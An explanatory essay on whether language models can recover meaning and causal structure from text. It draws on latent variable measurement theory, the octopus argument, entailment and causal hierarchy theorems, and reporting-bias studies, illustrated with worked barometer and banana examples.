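The errors are independent of F and of each other. The two scores then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so a pupil who is one standard deviation above average in vocabulary will be, on average, 0.64 standard deviations above average in arithmetic. Suppose a tutor drills one pupil on the words in the vocabulary test until her score rises by one standard deviation. Her arithmetic score does not change. An observer who used the correlation to predict a gain of 0.64 standard deviations would be wrong, because the drilling raised her vocabulary score without changing F, the cause that the two scores share.

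F is a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, trace this kind of model to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence. The model's central assumption, local independence, is that the scores no longer correlate among people with the same value of F. Borsboom and colleagues interpret F as the common cause of the scores. They argue that researchers who estimate F must also think that it exists, because an estimate can be wrong only if F has a true value.

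Other psychologists prefer network models, in which symptoms correlate because they affect one another, with no need for a hidden cause. In a network model of depression, worry keeps someone awake, lack of sleep makes them tired, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, which gives them more to worry about.

Correlations alone often cannot distinguish the two kinds of model. If a third test also depends on F with a weight of 0.8, every pair of tests correlates at 0.64. A network that instead links each pair of tests, without F, fits those correlations exactly. Each link has a strength of 0.39, measured as the correlation between two tests with the third held constant. If these links are causal, raising one score should raise the others, whereas in the common-cause model it would not affect them. Two models with hidden causes can be just as hard to tell apart. Borsboom and colleagues describe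 a pair that predict identical correlations, one with a single latent variable and the other with two.

The pseudonymous blogger tailcalled, in *[LDSL#2] Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, gives an example in favour of each kind. Clinicians often treat a patient's sleep directly, which would be strange if insomnia were only a sign of some broader illness. But nobody would try to stop global warming by making and shipping large amounts of ice, because melting ice is an effect of the warming. tailcalled concludes that the world is a network in which a few variables affect so many others that they work as common causes. People can observe the world only through such variables. A single ray of light doesn't show what object it bounced off, but many rays together do, because the object affected all of them. tailcalled is writing about psychology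 and never mentions language models, but the idea extends easily to text, since a big storm affects thousands of sentences.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

Even a real common cause may explain less than it seems to. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the item, holds the numbers in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. General intelligence is a variable on which people differ, not one of these steps. It can explain why Einstein scores higher than someone called John, but it doesn't describe how either man thinks.

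Statistics gathered across people leave open what is true of each person. Suppose 70% of the people at John's level of intelligence get a certain item right. Each of them may have a 70% chance of getting it right, or perhaps seven in ten would always get it right and the other three never would. One round of testing gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether John has a 70% chance or would always, or never, get the item right.

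For some attributes, such as height, a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between people. Platform shoes let a shorter person reach the same shelf as a taller one. For psychological attributes, this equivalence is an assumption, and often a bad one. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had their own arrangement of latent variables. When the researchers analysed everyone together at a single moment, a simple model with one or two latent variables fitted the group extremely well, even if it was wrong for most of the people in it.

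Molenaar's general argument uses ergodicity, a concept he brought to psychology from thermodynamics, according to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*. Roughly, results for a group carry over to its members if the same process governs everyone and doesn't drift over time. Molenaar and Campbell argue in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet such conditions, and that when they don't, researchers have to study how each person varies. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, likewise credit Molenaar's 2004 paper with showing that findings rarely transfer between groups and individuals. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have a slow pulse, but anyone's pulse speeds up during exercise.

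Weinberger argued in 2015 that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within a person, not only between people. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, granted that this objection brings out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. Whichever view is right, a correlation across people is not enough to predict what would happen if someone intervened on one of those people.

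Text raises the same difficulty, because much of what a language model learns comes from comparing different cases. Newspaper reports that mention twelve fire engines usually describe a building in ruins, and reports that mention one engine usually describe a scorched kitchen. The number of engines is therefore useful for predicting the word "destroyed", but sending another engine to a given fire would tend to reduce the damage. Text has one advantage over Lord's answer sheets because many stories follow a single case through time. A report that the blaze came under control once more crews arrived contains the within-case information that a comparison of separate fires lacks.

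### Text as a measurement

A language model's training data can be set beside a psychological test as follows.

| | Test | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | ability | the state of affairs that the text is about |
| Instrument | the items and their difficulty | the writer, the genre and the purpose |
| Error | slips and lucky guesses | typing mistakes and arbitrary choices of wording |
| Record | scores | words |

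A shipping forecast, an insurance claim, a novel and a message to a friend might all describe the same storm. Their wording would differ greatly, just as one pupil's scores differ between an easy test and a hard one.

Modellers already treat text as the output of something hidden. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) explains that they assume any distribution over strings of words arises from an underlying generative process. With the instrument included, that process looks like this:

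P(text) = Σ P(world) · P(writer | world) · P(text | world, writer)

The sum runs over every possible state of the world and every possible writer, where "writer" includes genre and purpose. Training pushes a language model toward matching the left-hand side. Many combinations of worlds and writers on the right-hand side give the same total, just as an average class can get the same scores on an easy test as a brilliant class gets on a moderate one. The two factors that involve the writer account for selective reporting.

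The equation doesn't identify the hidden variables as causes either. Any hidden variables satisfy it if they give the correct sum. Engineers use models of this form to generate pictures, and a model can match the pictures closely even if its hidden variables correspond to nothing anyone could name.

*Language is a Noisy Measure*, an essay published by the software research company Galois, comes close to making this argument about language models. It argues that the field has no theory of measurement for language, although words reflect the world incompletely and often wrongly. The essayist gives the example of her mother, whom no vocabulary, however large, could fully describe. The correlations a model learns from text therefore mix signal and noise, and the essay says researchers have so far done nothing to separate them.

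Calling the problem "noise" understates it, because only random errors average out over enough text. A writer's habits persist, just as an easy test stays easy when a pupil retakes it. Galois treats the complaint that internet text is a biased sample as a separate issue. On the measurement view, it is the more serious half of the same issue, because the people who wrote the text, and their reasons for writing it, are part of the instrument. The essay also claims that language models have no space of meanings to reason over, but nothing in measurement theory supports this claim about what happens inside the models.

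The analogy between test scores and text is limited because people write about causes as well as events, whereas the answer sheets in Lord's data didn't include explanations of the scores. But people's explanations are measurements too, and they can be wrong. For example, people have long written that going out with wet hair gives you a cold. To use causal statements well, a reader needs some idea of which writers tend to be right about which subjects.

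Unlike examinees, who all face the same questions, writers choose their own topics and read one another's work. Text can also change what it describes. A newspaper story about a weak bank may start a run on it, but a test score does not usually change the ability it measures.

Sources that disagree can still be informative. A school can find out which of two examiners is stricter by having both mark the same essays, and conflicting accounts of one event can likewise show how each writer slants things. So the unreliable and contradictory opinions in training text do not by themselves show that imitating it would produce a model of nonsense, as one commenter feared in response to *the limit of language models*, an essay on how far text prediction could go. The essay itself concedes a better reason for caution, which is that all of humanity's text may be compatible with many universes besides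 ours. Similarly, a set of test scores can fit many pairs of ability and difficulty.

### What several indicators can recover

The best reply to the argument from measurement is that a measure can be informative without resembling its cause. The height of a mercury column does not resemble heat, but it indicates temperature well. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. This definition does not require the results to be distributed like the attribute. Recovering the attribute from the results does not require observation to preserve probabilities either, though some arguments that models of text and models of images will converge assume that observation does preserve them.

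Measures often become informative when combined. One frame of a video shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. Two frames show both, although no individual pixel measures speed.

In 2009, Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes proved that three indicators are almost always enough to identify a hidden variable with a finite number of states, up to the names of the states. The indicators must be independent of one another given the hidden state, and it is sufficient for each to have at least as many possible values as there are states. The theorem assumes the exact probabilities are known, and estimating them accurately takes a lot of data.

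The barometer example shows why the third indicator matters when nobody records the pressure. Its model had five numbers: pressure was low on 20% of days, the barometer read low on 95% of those days and 5% of the others, and storms came on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others. A table of readings and storms has four cells that must add up to 100%, so it supplies only three independent numbers. If a farmer also notes whether the swallows are flying low, which they do on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others, independently of the barometer and the storms once the pressure is given, the model has seven numbers. The eight possible combinations of the three indicators also supply seven.

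The calculation is short. Let π be the share of low-pressure days, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which low pressure raises the chance of a low reading, a storm and low-flying swallows. These are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.60. The covariance of any two indicators, which measures how far they vary together, is

c₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂

and likewise for the other two pairs. The average product of all three indicators' deviations from their means is

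t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃

Someone with only the three records can calculate the covariances, which are 0.0792, 0.0864 and 0.0528, and t, which is 0.0285. Dividing the square of t by the product of the covariances makes the unknown d's cancel out:

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)) = 2.25

The solutions are π = 0.2 and π = 0.8. They describe the same weather with the names of the two states swapped, which is the relabelling that the theorem allows. We can then calculate the accuracy of each indicator. For example, c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ equals π(1 − π)d₁², which gives the correct value of 0.90 for the barometer. So the farmer could work out how good the barometer is without measuring the pressure, but could not tell from the numbers that the hidden variable was air pressure.

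This calculation is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a distorted record must be useless, but it assumes that one hidden variable accounts for all the connections among the indicators. A network in which the barometer affects the swallows, and both affect the storms, also has seven numbers and fits the three records perfectly. A fourth indicator would make the assumption testable, because the sixteen combinations would supply fifteen numbers and the model would need only nine. Even if the model passed that test, one arrow could still point the wrong way, as in the graph where the barometer reading causes the pressure.

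Text often supplies many indicators of one event. A storm may leave traces in a harbour log, a hospital's admissions book, a farmer's diary and a hundred insurance claims, most of them written by people who had no contact with one another. If these records agree, the storm is probably the reason. The pattern of any disagreements also helps to show which kinds of record are reliable.

Copying breaks the condition that makes this work. Suppose we replace the farmer's notes, the third record, with a second newspaper that reprints the barometer reading from the first. An analyst who treats the two papers and the storms as three independent indicators can still do the same calculation. The analyst will find that the hidden state occurs on 23% of days, that the barometer detects it without error, and that storms follow on 50% of those days and 6% of the others. These figures describe the printed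 reading, which the analyst has mistaken for the weather, and the calculation no longer recovers the air pressure.

Much text derives in this way from agency reports, encyclopedias and textbooks. Developers delete repeated passages from their training data, as Pietsch noted. This removes word-for-word copies but can miss an agency report that forty newspapers have each rewritten. Ten thousand pages that rely on one mistaken encyclopedia entry still count as a single indicator, and correcting the mistake requires text by someone who checked the claim.

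## What can be proved about recovering meaning and causes from text

A farmer with three weather records can recover a hidden state of the weather, but can't tell from the numbers that it is air pressure. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) give an informal argument that a system that learns only from text is in this position with every word. Theorems now cover parts of the question, but they concern idealised languages, writers and agents, so how much they show about real text depends on how closely it fits the idealisation.

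### The octopus

Bender and Koller define the meaning of an expression as its relation to what a speaker uses it to convey, which is about something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window open. Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn this relation because it learns from the expressions alone.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", a phrase it has often seen after similar messages.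 Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no useful answer. They think more messages would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise endless replies.

The octopus story, like Barenholtz's clay tablets, is more convincing about reference than about the structure of the world. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, but what it knows about catapults depends on what the islanders have written. If they had written for years about how ropes stretch, how far coconuts fly and why their gadgets broke, an octopus that predicted their messages well might give decent advice about using sticks without ever having seen one. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do much better, although their training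 has included more than predicting text.

Bender and Koller also give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, but not on the programs' outputs. They say it would be absurd to expect such a model to run a program. But they concede that the code includes unit tests, in which programmers write down the result that a piece of code should give. A learner that could recognise and interpret these tests might learn what Java means.

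### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turn that concession into a mathematical question. In their sense, an assertion shows a learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. For example, a programmer might set x to 3 and then write "assert x == 3". The English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" does much the same.

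The learner gets far more help than any corpus would give. It can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and the oracle always answers truthfully. After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. The learner emulates the language if comparing two representations always shows whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

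A learner can find which expressions have the same value by asking whether pairs of them are equal, provided that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Merrill and colleagues call this property strong transparency, and arithmetic has it. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at "8" and records that string's position in the list. It stops at the same place for "4+4", which establishes that the two sums are equal but not what "8" refers to.

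Emulation can fail when an expression's value varies with context. Consider a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Every program contains some number n, and the learner has to work out whether "n < M" has the same value as "True". Suppose the learner asks about n = 5, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the oracle answers yes each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,000,001, in which case the two expressions differ for every n from 1,000,001 upwards. For any finite list of questions, some finite M gives the same answers as an infinite M, so no algorithm can emulate every language in the family.

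This impossibility depends on the very strict requirement that the learner make no mistakes across infinitely many contexts. If M is at most a million, twenty questions are enough to find it, because each question can halve the range. A learner who could run these programs but couldn't look up M would be just as stuck as one who only had text, because it would see the same answers for the same values of n. The theorem looks more like the old problem of induction, which people who can see and touch things also face, than a weakness specific to learning from text.

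Natural language fits neither case well. It isn't strongly transparent, since "it", "today" and "the barometer fell" depend on context. In the theorem, though, context means only the surrounding text, while the truth of "the barometer fell" depends on what the barometer did. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect the extra complexity to make learning harder. That is plausible for reference to things outside the text. Real text also has no oracle, but it contains definitions, explanations and arguments as well as statements that two things are the same, which may make learning easier.

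### Reading entailment off probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that entailment can be determined from the probabilities of texts if writers choose their sentences in a certain way.

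The simplest writer picks at random among true sentences. Suppose that a third of writers have no cat, a third have one and a third have two, and that the only sentences are "I have two cats" and "I have a cat". At each step, a writer either picks a true sentence or stops, so writers with two cats have three options. The probability that a text begins "I have two cats. I have a cat." is therefore 1/3 (the share of writers with two cats) × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.037. The probability that it begins "I have two cats. I have two cats." is the same, which shows that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". The probability of "I have a cat. I have two cats." is also 0.037, but that of "I have a cat. I have a cat." is 0.12, because writers with one cat can write it too. So "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats".

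Real writers don't choose true sentences at random. The paper's main theorem assumes writers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which means that they try to be informative without wasting words. After writing x, such a writer adds y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information that y adds − cost of y)

where α sets how much information matters and the cost might be the sentence's length. Take x as "I have two cats" and y as "I have a cat". A reader who has read x learns nothing from y, so the information term is zero. Stopping also adds no information. If $ marks the end of the text, the ratio of continuing to stopping therefore depends only on the costs:

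p(x y) / p(x $) = exp(cost of $ − cost of y)

We don't know those costs, but repeating y adds no information either:

p(y y) / p(y $) = exp(cost of $ − cost of y)

So if x entails y, the two ratios are equal, and we can check this using only the probabilities of texts. Suppose that in a corpus, 200,000 texts consist only of "I have two cats" and 200 continue it with "I have a cat". Another 500,000 consist only of "I have a cat" and 500 repeat it. Both ratios are 1 in 1,000, so the pair passes the test. If 40,000 texts continue "I have two cats" with "One is orange", the ratio is 1 in 5. Repeating "One is orange" would be about as rare as other needless repetition, so the two ratios differ and that pair fails.

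The test can fail when y nearly contradicts x. Most people who write x could not truthfully add y, but the few who could would have a strong reason to add it, and the two effects can cancel out. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen acknowledged this in a later erratum.

The test also needs a great deal of text. The 2022 paper estimates that testing pairs of four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of texts it has never seen, but a text like "I have a cat. I have a cat." is so rare that a model can get its probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. In a toy language with three possible worlds and seven sentences, simple models trained on text from simulated writers did separate entailed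 pairs from others, and more data improved the separation.

A more general theorem in the same paper drops the assumptions about writers and covers any relation between the meanings of sentences. Text probabilities determine the relation if, whenever two possible assignments of meanings disagree about it, at least one text has a different probability under each. This makes the recoverability claim for meanings exact. Merrill and colleagues think any reasonable account of writers meets the condition, since what sentences mean obviously affects which ones people write. But the condition is stronger than that, because it requires every relevant difference in meaning to affect the probability of some text. The theorem also gives no method for finding the relation, and it assumes we already know how meanings lead writers to produce text.

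Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and several sizes of Meta's Llama, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They used sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities distinguished pairs with entailment from pairs without it well above chance, and models that predicted text better also did better on the test. But entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory predicted, so the test worked only with its sign reversed. The original direction held for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

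The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In samples from Wikipedia, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. Writers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. About 44% of these sentences were repetitions, as when a bar customer complained that his beer came with a lemon, then added "Not an orange- a lemon". Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. Allowing for writers who repeat themselves in case a reader misses something did not explain the reversal, but allowing for writers who build up to a conclusion might. Merrill and colleagues can't yet predict which way each construction will go, however, and they can't rule out errors in the models' probabilities.

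The probabilities contained information about entailment, as the theory predicted, but someone who relied on the published account of how writers behave would have read it backwards. Researchers found the right direction because they had labelled pairs to check against.

### Enderle's thermodynamic model

In *Toward a Thermodynamics of Meaning*, Enderle (2020) uses a model from the physics of gases to ask which properties a language must share with whatever it describes. A container of gas that can exchange heat with its surroundings settles at their temperature, so a thermometer inside also measures the temperature outside. Enderle treats text as the container and everything the text might be about as the surroundings, with words as the particles and meaning as the energy.

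The amount of meaning in a sentence depends on how many interpretations it rules out. "It stinks" suits countless situations, while a sentence giving the date and depth of a rainfall in Dubai suits very few. The probability of sentence i is then

p(i) = exp(β(μ₁N₁ + μ₂N₂ + … − E)) / Z

Here each N is the number of times a word occurs in the sentence, and each μ is that word's capacity for meaning. E is the sentence's total meaning, β is a constant, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the logarithm of Z with respect to one word's capacity and then another's gives the covariance of their counts, up to a constant factor. A table of which words occur together therefore also describes how a small change in one word's capacity for meaning would affect how often another is used.

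Enderle concludes that even simple models learn something about what text describes, namely how many interpretations fit a piece of language and how those interpretations vary together, though they don't learn what the text is about.

The conclusion requires the total amount of meaning and the total number of copies of each word to be fixed, and language to be in equilibrium with its subject matter. These assumptions are strange, as Enderle admits. A newspaper that prints "storm" doesn't limit how often anyone else can use the word, and equilibrium is unlikely while a language is changing quickly. The mathematical result about covariances is sound, but it holds for any probabilities of this form, even if the sentences describe nothing, so only the equilibrium assumption connects it to the world. Covariances are also symmetric, so like PMI they can't show which of two things causes the other.

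### The causal hierarchy theorem

Entailment doesn't reveal causes either, because "the needle fell" and "a storm came" can both be true without either entailing the other. The main result about causes is the causal hierarchy theorem, from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). The theorem starts from a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable gets its value from other variables and from unobserved background factors. We can use such a model to answer questions on three layers, which Judea Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. For example, a question about seeing is what a symptom reveals about a disease, one about doing is whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and one about imagining is whether a headache that went away would have gone without the aspirin.

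The theorem is that, for almost all causal models, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question about the layers above. "Almost all" means that exceptions exist, but the probability of picking one at random is zero. Collecting more observations or using more computing power doesn't help.

In an invented example by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with a symptom that occurs only in those with natural resistance to the disease. These people survive the disease, and the drug harms everyone else.

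The barometer works the same way. Over 1,000 days, the figures used earlier give this table:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 116 | 114 |
| High reading | 44 | 726 |

Two of the earlier graphs produce exactly this table: the pressure model, in which air pressure affects both the reading and the weather, and the needle model, in which the reading affects the weather directly. They make different predictions about what happens when someone moves the needle by hand.

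| Chance of a storm | Pressure model | Needle model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees a low reading | 50% | 50% |
| Someone sees a high reading | 6% | 6% |
| Someone forces the needle low | 16% | 50% |
| Someone forces the needle high | 16% | 6% |

### A report that breaks the tie

Daily bulletins alone can't distinguish the two models. Suppose the corpus also contains a letter whose writer tossed a coin each morning and held the needle down whenever it came up heads. This happened on twenty mornings, and three of those afternoons were stormy. The pressure model predicts about three storms and the needle model about ten, so the letter favours the pressure model by about 250 to 1. A letter reporting a single push and a calm afternoon would favour the pressure model by only 1.7 to 1.

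The letter doesn't violate the causal hierarchy theorem. A corpus is observational data about utterances, since a model that learns from it did not make anyone write them. But some of the utterances report experiments. The letter in effect adds a column to the table of days, showing whether someone was holding the needle. The theorem still applies to this larger table, so a reader has to bring assumptions to it. As the philosopher Nancy Cartwright put it, "No causes in, no causes out". The reader has to assume that the writer decided when to push the needle by tossing a coin, not by looking at the sky. If the writer had held the needle down only on bright mornings, there would have been few storms whether or not the needle affected the weather. The reader must also assume that the writer is telling the truth.

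These assumptions are modest compared with what they let us learn, and other text can support them, for example if the writer describes the coin or neighbours repeat the experiment. The greater danger is selective reporting. Suppose people push needles down at random on 1,000 days and storms follow on 160 of them. If they write about every push followed by a storm but only a tenth of the others, the corpus will contain 160 stories with a storm and 84 without. A naive reader would conclude that pushing the needle down brings a storm 66% of the time, which is even worse than the needle model.

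An honest report may also fail to rule out other models. A model in which storms themselves pull the needle down fits the original table too, and like the pressure model, it predicts storms on 16% of days when someone pushes the needle. A different report would count against it, such as a report that the needle fell when someone put a barometer in a glass jar on a calm day and pumped out the air.

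The hierarchy theorem rules out learning causes from a record of readings and storms alone, but not from text that reports experiments. Whether a particular cause can be learned from text depends on whether someone intervened on it, wrote about the result, and gave readers enough reason to believe the report.

### When good decisions require a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions after something in its environment changes. An agent here is anything that chooses between options to get a good result, such as a weather forecaster. An agent's regret is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible agent.

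Suppose a forecaster sees the barometer, predicts either a storm or a calm day, and gets a point for each correct prediction. It then learns that someone has forced the needle low. The best prediction is calm according to the pressure model, but a storm according to the needle model, which makes a storm very slightly more likely than not. The forecaster's choice therefore shows which model fits its behaviour.

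The forecaster's choices can also reveal probabilities. Suppose we also tell the forecaster that some outside power will cause a storm with probability q, and otherwise leave the weather alone. With the needle forced low, the total chance of a storm in the pressure model is q + (1 − q) × 0.16. This reaches one half when q is about 0.405, so the forecaster should switch from predicting calm to predicting a storm at that point. Someone who knew only the value of q at the switch could calculate the 16%. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for every variable that affects the result.

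The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice does not affect the environment and the best choice depends on how the environment behaves. The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't see, and it is told which intervention has taken place. Its choices determine the true causal model if its regret is zero, and an approximate model that may omit weak causes if its regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can make good decisions under all these interventions.

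They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To judge which patients there are most at risk without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem establishes that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model. It doesn't show that a diagram of pressure, needles and storms exists anywhere inside the agent, or how to train such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, so their result also implies that, without further assumptions, no training method can turn the table of readings and storms into a forecaster that stays reliable when someone forces the needle.

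A low average loss on ordinary text does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the test text comes from the same sources as the training text. To meet them, a language model would have to give good answers about what happens when someone changes each part of the weather, including changes that nobody has written about. Good answers about a smaller set of changes should still reveal some causal knowledge, as Richens and Everitt expect, but not the whole causal structure.

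They also expected the result to extend to agents whose choices affect their surroundings. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), deals with that case. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues prove a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of such goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and an observer can extract those predictions from its choices. This could apply to a chatbot that books flights or repairs software. But such chatbots are usually trained on the results of their own actions as well as on text, so the theorem could show that one has a model of its environment, but not that the model came from text.

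## How far word frequencies depart from the frequencies of things

Proofs about learning from text depend on assumptions about how writers choose what to write, and only counting words in real text can show how writers actually choose. Their choices make word counts very different from the frequencies of things, but networks trained on the same text often reflect the world much more accurately than the counts do.

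*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compared word frequencies with how likely events are. It used 70 openings, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. For "baking a cake inside", the endings were an oven, an airfryer, a freezer and a sigh. A program that estimated each ending's probability by counting word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate probable endings from improbable ones, or improbable ones from impossible ones. Five neural language models, from the small GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, separated all four kinds. OLMo-7B, which was trained on the same collection the program counted, also came to separate the kinds during training.

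Most of these phrases are too rare in text for their probabilities to be estimated by counting. A network can still estimate them by combining what people write about cakes, baking and freezers, even if its training text never mentions a cake in a freezer. But its estimates did not match the probabilities of the events. People rated the impossible and the inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, at 5 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the models gave the inconceivable endings clearly lower probabilities. Neither kind of event ever happens, but people do describe impossible events when they write about magic.

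### Reporting bias as a formula

A simple formula describes reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them:

frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × rate of mention

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the rate of mention is the average number of times people write about each occurrence. Frequencies in text match those in the world only if the rate of mention is the same for everything.

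In an example with invented numbers, 90% of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 10% are green. People mention a yellow banana's colour 1% of the time and a green banana's colour 20% of the time.

| | Bananas | Rate of mention | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Green | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Green gets 20 of the 29 mentions, or 69%, and yellow gets the other 9. A corpus ten times as large would have 200 mentions of green and 90 of yellow, so green's share would still be 69%, and more text of the same kind would not correct it.

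Anyone who knows the rates of mention can calculate the true numbers, as with the newspaper that reported only one calm day in forty. Without those rates, the same 29 mentions also fit a world in which 69% of bananas are green and people mention both colours equally often. To decide between these worlds, a reader would need other text, such as a recipe that warns against using bananas that are still green.

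### What people leave out

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) provides the standard evidence that rates of mention vary, using counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Inhaled" was nearly six times as common as "exhaled", and "was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". People wrote about someone's head 400 times as often as about someone's spleen. They wrote "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

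For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme had real frequencies to set beside the counts. Dividing one by the other gives a rough rate of mention:

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions on the web | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web pages also discuss crashes in other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparison. On these figures, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

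Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why word frequencies differ from the frequencies of things. Writers leave out what readers already know, as Grice's principles of conversation would predict, and they write about what interests people. So writers rarely mention that a man has two legs. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed, even when it is unsurprising, but rarely the number of chipmunks killed. An unusual fact can also be too dull to mention, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep. This makes the bias hard to correct, because a rule that lowered the estimated frequency of all rare events would also lower it for such scratches, which are already underreported.

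Some sentences do reveal what normally happens, even though their writers didn't mean to. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they usually sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme recommended that programs look for constructions like these instead of counting plain statements. They didn't expect this to solve the whole problem, because people hardly ever write down some basic facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

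### How selection distorts dependencies

Unequal rates of mention can also change which things seem to go together. Suppose that in some town there is a fire on 10% of days and a burglary on 10% of days, independently of each other. The local paper reports only on days with at least one of them. Over 1,000 days, the town has:

| | Burglary | No burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 10 | 90 |
| No fire | 90 | 810 |

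The paper covers 190 of these 1,000 days. A fire appears in 100 of the 190 reports, or 53%, but in only 10% of the reports that mention a burglary, so fires and burglaries look negatively associated. Their PMI is zero in the town and about −2.4 in the paper. Someone who assumed the paper's statistics matched the town's might conclude that burglaries prevent fires. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

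A reader who assumes that fires and burglaries are independent can calculate the number of quiet days from the three numbers in the paper, as 90 × 90 / 10 = 810. To test whether they are independent, the reader has to find the number of quiet days some other way, for example from the gaps between the dates of the reports.

Real text has the same problem. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen has little reason to add that the person was born in Canada, but may well mention an "Egyptian-born Canadian". A program that counted the birthplaces of Canadians in text would therefore overestimate how many were born abroad. Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common knowledge, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in its database were famous.

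### Typical colours

Early language models did not correct for reporting bias, and sometimes made it worse. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared published statistics on how often Americans do various things with web counts and with scores from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured each gap with D(p ‖ q), which also appears in a language model's loss. The gap was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the corpus did. This is a harsh test, because the most likely word after "The person is" need not describe what people do most often.

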